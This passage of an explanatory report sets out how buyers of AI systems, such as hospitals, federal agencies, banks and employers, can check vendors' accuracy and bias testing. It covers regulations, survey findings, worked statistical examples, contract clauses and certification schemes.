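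| US guidance for banks | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Not enforceable, and excludes generative AI |
| US rule on certified health records | Not required | Required for predictive tools supplied with the software | Not required | In force, but the government has proposed to drop it |
| New York City's hiring law | Required for bias only | A published summary | Not always required | In force, with weak enforcement |

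### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main testing duties on the vendors of "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The second is systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws include the one on medical devices, so most AI systems that read medical scans would be in the second group.

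Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which requires a vendor to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The test data must be representative enough for the system's intended purpose and take account of the kind of place where people will use it. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the measures used to assess it and any known circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

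These duties would rule out some of the habits that make a system look ready when it isn't, such as picking a pass mark after seeing the scores. But the act sets no minimum accuracy. It requires an "appropriate" level, and the European Commission only has to encourage the development of ways to measure it. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose, which the vendor defines, so the declared accuracy gives little assurance to a hospital that plans to use the system for something else.

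The vendor often judges its own compliance too. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, vendors of non-biometric Annex III systems follow "internal control", a procedure with no outside assessor. Vendors of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation authorised by governments to assess products. Medical devices go through the checks in medical-device law, which will also cover the AI requirements. The Commission had not yet updated its *Article 43* page for this year's amendments, but *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a more recent guide, still lists internal control as one of two routes.

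Buyers have much lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk, and those who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The article does not require buyers to measure accuracy before use. A hospital probably would not be in breach if it never compared the alerts with its patients' diagnoses, though it might be if it fed the system scans from an unsuitable machine.

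None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The legislators explained that technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess and supervise vendors, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

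Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never receive a declared accuracy figure if the vendor makes no significant design changes.

A European Union amendment should help buyers who want to test now. It lets them use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, which previously only vendors of high-risk systems had a legal basis to do. The provision applies only in exceptional cases, where the data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

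### US federal agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

OMB memo M-25-21 sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used for diagnosis, so AI that reads scans in a federal veterans' hospital would normally count. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must run tests that reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they met the requirements. They must stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them.

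An agency must test an AI system even if the vendor keeps the model secret. If it has no access to the code, model or data, it must test in another way, for instance by sending queries to the system and observing the outputs. It may also give its test data to the vendor and get the results back. This is convenient, but an agency that hands over its only 800 labelled scans can't be sure that the vendor won't use them to develop the next version.

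The purchasing memorandum is stricter on this point. In OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies that run independent evaluations must use data they have defined themselves. The data should be out of the vendor's reach and as similar as possible to what the system will meet in use. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, and to renewals of older contracts. It requires agencies to:

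- test the products on offer before awarding a contract, "to the greatest extent practicable";
- secure the access and time they need to evaluate the system during the contract;
- monitor the vendor closely if they let it do the testing, and obtain results "detailed enough for the testing to be independently verified or reproduced", if practicable;
- write the vendor's testing procedures into the contract, and refuse any term that stops them from sharing the results internally.

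This comes closer than the other rules to requiring verified testing. The last item also prohibits restrictions on sharing the results, but only within the federal government, so a state hospital considering the same product would not necessarily see what a federal hospital had found.

OMB encourages, but does not require, contract terms that hold a new version to performance standards before release, or that make the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short. Without such a term, an agency could test one version thoroughly and then use another for most of the contract.

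The testing duties have exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, but M-25-21 gives no figure for either. The lack of a limit could matter, because New York City kept its business chatbot in "beta" for more than two years. The memoranda set out what agencies should do but are not evidence of how many do it.

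### Banks and health records

Banks have a longer tradition of checking the models they rely on, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. On April 17, 2026, three US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on these checks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now treats validating vendors' products as an important part of managing model risk, even if the vendor will not share its code, data or methods. Under the guidance, a bank should learn how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs. The bank should then compare the model's outputs with real outcomes to check that the model is accurate and still fits the bank's purpose.

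Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier, but should then consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. That would help with the New York problem, where some people who approved performance tests were also responsible for delivering the project.

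All of this is advice, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three supervisors, confirms that they will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the advice to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The advice leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". A large bank therefore has detailed advice on validating a conventional credit-scoring model it buys, but has to rely on its general risk management if it buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. The OCC said in April that the supervisors planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

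The US rule on health records instead requires disclosure. Companies that sell certified electronic health record software must give customers detailed information about any predictive tool they supply as part of that software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). This information, which the government calls a "model card", includes the tool's measured validity and fairness and any external validation. Companies have had to comply since December 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

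The rule does not require anyone to run a new test, and at best it gives a hospital documented evidence. That evidence is still useful for a tool like Epic's sepsis model, because the hospital can compare the vendor's account with its own results. The rule usually would not cover software that reads scans if the hospital bought it separately from another company.

The disclosures may not last, because ONC, the federal office for health technology, proposes to remove the model-card requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The removal is part of a plan to drop 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It was still a proposal in August 2026. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

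The point about clinical utility may be fair, since a doctor treating a patient is unlikely to read a model card. But a purchasing committee has more time and more use for one. If the vendor documents its test once, hundreds of hospitals can read the result. Without that document, each hospital has to ask for the result or run its own test.

### What hospitals report

The best figures on how much buyers check AI systems themselves come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive AI, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

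| Hospitals that evaluated their models for | All or most models | Some or few models | Total | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% | |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% | |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after launch, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

A hospital with ten models counts towards the 74% even if it checked only one of them for bias. The lower figure, 57%, is a better guide to whether a hospital has checked a given model, though one that checked "most" of its models may have skipped the riskiest.

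The same distinction explains why two analyses of the 2023 survey appear to conflict. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The government's totals are 80% and 73%. Nong's figures almost certainly count only the hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The government's figures on that basis are 63% and 44%, and the two-point difference between the accuracy figures could come from how each team weighted the answers or handled missing ones.

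The totals barely changed between the two years, but the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have done more, while few others started. This is a rough reading, because the same hospitals may not have answered both times.

In 2024, 82% of surveyed hospitals said they evaluated accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that said they did not. For bias, 74% said they had tested, about 21% didn't know, and about 5% said they had not. The share that tested for bias could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 95%, depending on how many of the hospitals that didn't know had tested.

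Some of the uncertainty may arise because the survey reached the wrong person. It goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. But only 41% of hospitals hold their IT staff accountable for evaluating predictive AI, the lowest share for any group Chang and colleagues list, compared with 66% for special AI committees and 60% for department heads. The chief information officer might not know about a test that the cardiologists ran. It is also possible that three-quarters of hospitals name several responsible groups and that, in some of them, each group assumes another has done the evaluation.

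The hospitals' answers are also unverified. A hospital that compared a model's predictions with 5,000 patient outcomes and one that looked at 30 charts could both truthfully say they evaluated its accuracy. The published figures do not show what the hospitals found, or whether they tested the model before they began using it. In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded. The researchers adjusted for differences in size, ownership, region and similar traits, but could not adjust for the possibility that better-run hospitals are more willing to answer questions about their practices.

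Hospitals check least if they are small, rural, independent or government-owned, or if they do not use the leading brand of record software. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital, also check less. Many such hospitals do not use predictive AI, so they have nothing to check. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems.

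Nong points out that, among hospitals that do use it, rural and other under-resourced ones tend to buy their models "off the shelf", while richer ones can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house. This is worrying because a vendor that develops its product at large hospitals will have the least evidence about small rural ones, where a local test is also least likely.

### New York City's hiring law

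New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than most rules in requiring an outside test and public results. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have needed an independent bias audit less than a year old. They must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

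The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it could face a claim under other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't cover accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would probably do very well. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, which may not reflect its own applicants or cut-off score.

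Very few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or has ignored the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a poor ratio also has more reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

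Enforcement has not cleared this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Relying on complaints was likely to work badly because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part in the decision, let alone what its selection rates were.

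### Medical devices with published evidence

Often, an AI scan reader cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, has not been through a clinical study, or the study is not public. Most AI devices reach the US market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which does not always require new evidence from patients.

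In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorisations of AI devices. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Only 22 devices had evidence from a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which patients get the new method.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covered 903 devices and found clinical performance studies reported for 505, or 56%. For 218 devices, the public documents stated that no such study had been done. Of the 505 studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. A hospital would therefore usually have had to find out for itself whether a device missed more emergencies in older patients.

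The two counts use different definitions, so their similar percentages do not show that the rate stayed the same. Both are also somewhat dated. The FDA's list had passed 1,200 devices by mid-2025, and a hospital considering a newer product would need to check that product's own record. A missing publication does not mean that a device works badly, since the maker may have given the FDA laboratory results, or tests on stored images, that were adequate for a low-risk product.

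### Why buyers do not test

Nong attributes the gap between hospitals to money and technical expertise. The required sample sizes support this explanation, since a test of a given precision needs about as many cases in a small hospital as in a large one. The bias test in the earlier example, which compared the system's sensitivity in two groups of patients, needs about 8,000 scans if the groups are the same size.

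| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Time to collect 8,000 scans | About one month | About 19 months |
| Radiologist's time to label them, at one minute each | 133 hours | 133 hours |
| Labelling time per 1,000 scans in a year | 1.3 hours | 27 hours |

The vendor would probably have released another version by the time the small hospital finished. The hospital might also have only one or two radiologists, and labelling old scans would take time away from reading new ones.

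Lack of access is another obstacle. The bank supervisors acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary, and some licences forbid the customer to test the product at all. A federal agency can insist on better terms because it is a large customer acting on OMB's instructions, but a vendor might rather lose a sale than give a 20-bed hospital the same terms.

Employers may also avoid testing because the results could be used against them. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while an employer that has never calculated the ratio has nothing to disclose. Not having tested is a poor defence if the tool does discriminate, but the legal risk may partly explain why employers in New York have not published results.

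These reasons explain a lack of large tests better than a lack of small ones. Cost can explain why a rural hospital has not measured bias to within a few points, but it is a weaker explanation for not reading the model card that came with the software, or for not comparing the system's first few hundred outputs with what happened to the patients. For the larger tests, Nong's study recommends financial incentives and technical support for hospitals, and stronger regulatory oversight. Small hospitals could also share the work. Ten hospitals with similar patients and the same product could together collect the 8,000 scans in about two months.

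## How can a buyer verify a vendor's testing?

A buyer can verify a vendor's testing by first turning the sales claim into a statement that could be shown to be false. The buyer then asks for the evidence behind it and checks that evidence by recalculating the results, repeating some of the tests and trying new cases. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads referral letters and lists the drugs each patient takes. The vendor says the tool is "96% accurate", based on a test with 500 letters.

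### Making the claim testable

The hospital can write out what it thinks the claim means and ask the vendor to confirm or correct it.

| Detail | Testable version of "96% accurate" |
|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, with the same instructions and drug dictionary that the hospital will get |
| Task | List every drug the patient currently takes, with the dose |
| Population | Letters from family doctors to hospital clinics, typed or handwritten |
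| Measure | Share of letters for which the whole list matches a pharmacist's |
| Threshold | The tool answers if its confidence score is at least 0.7, and otherwise passes the letter to staff |
| Error range | 96%, with a 95% interval of 94% to 97% |

The vendor's corrections may reveal what the 96% measures. If it is the share of drugs the system got right, and a typical letter lists eight, only about 72% of the lists would be completely correct (0.96^8, assuming independent errors).

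The measure also has to suit the task. *Validation and verification*, the College of Policing's guidance for police forces in England and Wales, tells them to use precision and recall (other names for PPV and sensitivity) instead of accuracy to judge tools that predict or classify, because accuracy is unsuitable for rare events. Accuracy is more defensible for the letters, since every letter has a drug list to get right, but the hospital should still count omitted drugs and invented drugs separately.

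TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* recommends that the buyer write the first document in the file before reading the vendor's documents. It should set out the task, the people affected, the current process and the decisions that must stay with staff. Otherwise, a capable product can easily impress a buyer who has not decided what it is for.

### What to ask for

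| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan dated before the results | The vendor chose the measure and pass mark in advance | The vendor may have run earlier tests that the plan leaves out, or changed the date |
| Description of the test data | Where the letters came from and how the vendor chose them | "Real-world data" may mean letters from one clinic, or letters the developers had already worked with |
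| Scoring rules | What counted as correct | The rules may be lenient, for example by accepting the right drug with the wrong dose |
| Results for each case | The reported figure follows from the individual results | The file may leave out some cases |
| Results by subgroup | Whether errors cluster in some kinds of letter or patient | The vendor may have chosen the groups after seeing the results, or the groups may be tiny |
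| Failures | What the mistakes look like | The vendor may show only the mild ones |
| Number of runs and versions tried | Whether the figure is typical or the best of several | The vendor may count only its "official" runs |
| Changes since the test | Whether the result still applies | The list may omit changes by the supplier of the underlying model |

The last row matters because every document in the file can be accurate and still describe a system that has since changed. TAIRC recommends a dated record of the exact configuration the vendor tested, including anything a reseller or integrator has added. The hospital can compare this record with what the vendor installs.

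### Model cards

Many vendors will answer a buyer's request for evidence of testing with a model card, a short document that typically describes a model's intended use, training and test results. Cards save work because the vendor writes one for all its customers, and a common format makes products easier to compare. But a card can follow a standard format and still contain no test results.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes templates for documenting models and datasets. Of the eight fields in the basic model template, only the one identifying the model is required, so evaluation is optional. The templates don't cover the filters and other parts that surround a model in a product. Amironesei and Dunietz say they left whole systems for future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. CADE's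 *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the centre, a US advocacy group, also wants clearer advice on fitting the templates to an organisation's size and resources.

The draft gives buyers a way to ask for more through a "profile", which anyone may write. A profile adapts a template to a particular domain and can make optional fields compulsory. A group of hospitals could write one that requires results broken down by age group and type of letter, and ask every vendor to follow it. The draft also expects public documents to be less complete than those for customers, so a buyer who has found only the public card should ask whether a fuller version exists.

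Vendors have good reasons to leave some things out of their documents. Writing and updating them takes staff time, and longer documents are harder to keep current. Detailed test results can also help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

### Recalculating and rerunning

Some checks require only arithmetic. In a test of 500 letters, each letter is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a reported accuracy of 96.3% would be impossible if every letter counted equally.

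For a fuller check, the hospital needs a file with one row per letter, giving the pharmacist's list, the tool's list, the confidence score, the version and the date. It can then recount the correct answers, look for duplicate letters and calculate results for groups the vendor didn't report. It should also look for missing rows. If the vendor collected 520 letters and the tool passed 20 to staff, the 96% covers only the 500 letters the tool answered. Out of all 520, the tool produced a correct list for 480, or 92%. Either figure may be useful, but the hospital needs to know which one the vendor reported.

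Recalculation cannot show whether the vendor ran the tests as described. For that, the hospital should repeat a random part of them, choosing the letters only after the vendor has handed over its results. If 5% of the recorded results are wrong, a rerun of 60 letters has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

If the tool always gives the same answer to the same letter, even one mismatch with the vendor's results needs an explanation. If its answers vary between runs, the hospital should run the 60 letters several times and check whether the vendor's results fall within the normal variation.

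A vendor may be unable to share the letters because they contain other hospitals' patient data. It could instead let the buyer pick 60 row numbers and watch the vendor's staff run those letters through the system. This is weaker evidence, since the buyer has to trust that the system being run is the one on sale.

Finally, the hospital should test the tool on letters the vendor has never seen. The College of Policing expects forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. The hospital could draw 100 letters at random from last month's and have a pharmacist list the drugs in each before seeing the tool's answers. At five minutes a letter, this would take about eight hours.

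Tools that write longer text need a different comparison. For software that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, the College suggests giving the same transcripts to the tool and to someone who does the job routinely. An expert then compares the two versions, presented in random order. The College also advises running the tool several times on the same text to see how consistent its output is.

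### When the vendor gets 96% and the buyer gets 88%

Suppose the tool gets 88 of the hospital's 100 letters right. Across both tests it made 32 errors in 600 letters, 20 of them in the vendor's 500 and 12 in the hospital's 100. If the tool were equally accurate on both sets, the 32 errors would be scattered among the 600 letters at random, and about five would land in the hospital's 100. The chance that 12 or more would land there is

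P(12 or more) = sum over k from 12 to 32 of [C(32, k) × C(568, 100 − k) ÷ C(600, 100)]

This comes to about 0.3% by Fisher's exact test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap between the two rates is much less certain, with an interval from about 1 to 15 percentage points.

The test assumes that the letters are independent. If both sets contained five letters from each doctor's practice, and errors within a practice had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3. A gap of 8 points or more in either direction would then arise by chance about 6% of the time. The hospital would need letters from more practices to draw a firm conclusion.

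If chance is unlikely to explain the gap, the hospital should check its own setup. It may have scanned the letters at a lower resolution or left out the drug dictionary. To find out, it can run 100 of the vendor's letters on its own installation. If the tool gets about 96 right, the installation is probably fine, and the gap comes from the hospital's letters or how it scored them. If the tool gets about 88 right, the hospital should check the version, the settings and the vendor's records.

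The pharmacist may also have made mistakes. A second pharmacist could review the 12 apparent errors together with some of the 88 apparent successes, without knowing which are which. Reviewing the errors alone could only raise the score. If the review overturned five of the errors and none of the successes, the score would be 93%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

Another possibility is that the hospital's letters are harder:

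| | Vendor's letters | Hospital's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 441 of 450 (98%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Handwritten | 39 of 50 (78%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| All | 480 of 500 (96%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |

Here the tool's results for each kind of letter are the same in both tests, and the whole gap arises because half of the hospital's letters are handwritten. The vendor reported its result honestly, but the hospital should still expect about 88%. It could also use the tool only for typed letters.

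If the tool also did worse on the hospital's typed letters, the mix of letters would not fully explain the gap. The vendor's test letters might have leaked into the training data, or the vendor might have used them to choose the settings or reported only the best of several runs. The hospital can ask for the results of the other runs and for a test on new letters from the clinics that supplied the original 500. A clearly lower score on the new letters would point to leakage or selection, because they would come from the same clinics.

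A better result would not have proved the vendor right either. A test with 100 letters would show a statistically significant gap more than 80% of the time if the tool's true accuracy at the hospital were 88%, but only about 40% of the time if it were 92%.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the buyer can do | What the buyer still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure accuracy on its own cases, compare groups, repeat and reword cases, and rerun a fixed set to detect changes | Which version answered, what the training data contained, and often why an answer was wrong |
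| Queries and logs | Also match each answer to a version, and see which documents the system retrieved and which actions it took | Anything the vendor does not record, and the training data |
| The model itself | Also freeze the version, test it as often as needed, and keep the test cases away from the vendor | Usually the training data, and any parts of the product that the vendor keeps |

Query access is enough for most checks on the letter-reading tool. Its main drawback is that the vendor of a hosted system receives every test case the buyer submits, which makes it hard to follow OMB's rule about keeping test data out of the vendor's reach. OMB also requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. A buyer can further reduce the risk by never sending the correct answers and by replacing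 cases after a few tests.

Logs help explain errors. If the letter tool gave the wrong dose, a log might show whether it misread the letter or looked up the wrong entry in the dictionary. But logs record what a system did and may not show why. A new US federal contract clause requires summaries of an AI agent's recorded actions, with the warning that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

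A buyer that has the model itself can control which version it runs, while a buyer with only query access has to rely on the vendor's promise not to change the model and on rerunning its own tests. The College of Policing tells police forces to make sure a tool is locked before they try it in real conditions, because it could otherwise change in ways that are hard to test. The College also warns that forces may be limited in how they can correct bias in an off-the-shelf product if they don't have its code.

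### Trade secrets and bans on testing

Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but a buyer can do most of these checks without seeing either. TAIRC argues that secrecy should affect how a vendor discloses evidence but should not end the inquiry. It suggests confidential annexes, controlled test environments, narrow audit rights and outside assessors.

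A licence term that forbids testing is a bigger obstacle, and the buyer should ask the vendor to remove it before signing, as the law school in the earlier example did. Vendors may fear that a buyer will run a poor test and publish the result. As a compromise, the buyer could test freely but give the vendor two weeks to respond before publishing anything. If the vendor refuses to allow any testing, the buyer can still read its documents but should not treat the vendor's own testing as verified.

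Buyers also have a reason to keep their test cases secret, since a vendor who knows them can prepare for them. The June 2026 draft of the US federal clause let the government benchmark a system without showing the contractor its tests, data or methods (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A vendor can fairly object that it can't challenge a bad result without seeing the test. The buyer could show the vendor the failed cases afterwards and use new ones next time.

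### Contract terms

The federal clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause as a starting point for private buyers, who may not have the government's bargaining power.

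| Buyer's right | GSA's term, as Zava describes it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test the product | The government may run automated benchmarks on the system as its own users have it | The vendor only has to make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Test a replacement model | Access to the old and new models together, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The vendor only has to make reasonable efforts |
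| Learn about harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes performance worse or weakens safeguards | The seven days start only when the vendor identifies the change |

Under the US General Services Administration's AI contract clause, a vendor's notice of a change must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those that users accept by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It should override most vendor bans on testing.

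Zava advises buyers to try out these rights during a pilot, for example by running a benchmark on the actual product. Buyers should also have their own test cases ready, because a 30-day window is of little use to an organisation that needs six weeks to assemble a test.

OMB gives quarterly or twice-yearly evaluations as examples of retesting during a contract, and it encourages agencies to tie payment to performance. A private contract could require a retest after every major update and let the buyer return to the old version if the new one fails. It should also state the pass mark.

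Vendors pushed back against GSA's drafts and won some changes. The June draft added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes this addition to industry concerns. In August, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, still objected to the compliance burden and to duties that it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The objection about open-weight models is reasonable, because their developers may not know who uses them and so may be unable to notify every user of changes.

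*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final version dropped some of the duties for open models and made other changes that industry groups had requested. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). The clause is too new to show whether agencies will use their testing rights.

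### Vendors who rent the model

Many vendors build on another company's model and cannot stop that company from replacing it. Under GSA's clause, when a third party withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the buyer within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet on November 30. A vendor that took five business days to pass this on would leave its customers with about 54 days' notice, and the vendor would need some of that time to adapt its own product. Zava suggests asking to see the original notice and the vendor's plan for the move. The buyer should also check that its testing software will remain available, since OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation service to shut down on November 30 too.

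Government tests of the underlying model are not enough for a buyer. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but it does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation, as the business publication Raconteur points out.

### Buyers with few staff

A small buyer can start with the checks that take the least time. Someone comfortable with a spreadsheet could probably recalculate the vendor's figures in an afternoon, and labeling 100 local cases may take only a day or two. TAIRC suggests that small agencies can also narrow what they use the system for, share testing facilities or require the vendor to support the test. The vendor's staff can set up the software and export the results, as long as the buyer chooses the cases and keeps the answer key.

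Sharing results would save more work than sharing facilities, but it seems to be uncommon even in large organisations. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found in April 2026 that the agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from them, TAIRC reports. The office warned that agencies could repeat mistakes and miss the chance to reuse good contract terms, such as those on testing. OMB had ordered an online repository for AI purchasing, which may include standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only federal executive agencies can use it.

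The College of Policing has set up a panel of research and evaluation specialists to advise police forces in England and Wales on their testing plans and scrutinise those plans. A force still has to run its own test, but the panel can tell it if its sample is too small, so it doesn't need a statistician on staff for that. Hospital associations or groups of local councils could offer their members the same service and keep a shared file of vendors' claims and members' results.

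## Can independent assessors and certificates close the gap?

Independent assessors can do checks that many buyers cannot do themselves. But a certificate or outside audit often doesn't answer the buyer's main question of how often this product will be wrong in this setting. Whether it does depends on what the assessor examined. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* points out that many different activities go by the same name.

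The table shows three services that an outside firm might sell to the vendor of the letter-reading tool, who claims 96% accuracy.

| Service | What the assessor does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the system | Runs the tool on letters the vendor did not choose | Whether those letters resemble the hospital's |
| Auditing the vendor's tests | Checks the 500 results, the scoring and the method | Whether the tool does as well on anything else |
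| Certifying the vendor's process | Checks that the vendor has procedures for managing AI and follows them | How many letters the tool gets wrong |

NIST's tests on hidden data belong in the first row, though they cover models and not products.

An outsider auditing a vendor's tests can rerun them, review the method, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. A rerun may expose a scoring error that a review of the method on paper would miss. A review of the reasoning relies on documents, which may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it does work.

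Vendors also hire outsiders when they lack the staff or expertise for some tests. The forum calls this "supplementation" and distinguishes it from work that evaluates the developer's claims. A vendor that says it "worked with outside experts" may therefore have had help with its tests without anyone checking them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, not its software. The organisation must, for example, assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibility for them and correct problems it finds. A certificate means an outside auditor found that the organisation met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. The auditor typically reads procedures, interviews staff and looks at a sample of records.

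The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a product. Organisations have to decide how to test their systems and what counts as good enough. Suppose one vendor requires its letter-reading tool to get 95% of letters right and measures 96%, while another requires 70% and measures 72%. Both vendors have followed their own procedures and could hold a certificate, although the second vendor's tool gets more than a quarter of letters wrong.

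A certificate is still useful evidence about the vendor. A company that keeps good records of versions, tests and complaints is more likely to have the documents a buyer needs, and the buyer can ask for them. The buyer should also read the certificate's scope, since it may leave out the product on sale.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). These requirements make a certificate more credible but do not widen what it covers. An accreditor can check the certifier, and the certifier can check the vendor's procedures, without anyone outside the vendor running the tool on any letters.

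Some newer schemes add product tests. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose company sells accredited AI assurance, describes a joint offering from a US accountants' body and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. These tests can still miss model versions. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A vendor that adopted each one would use three models in six months, and two quarterly tests could cover only two.

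### The Carnegie Mellon framework

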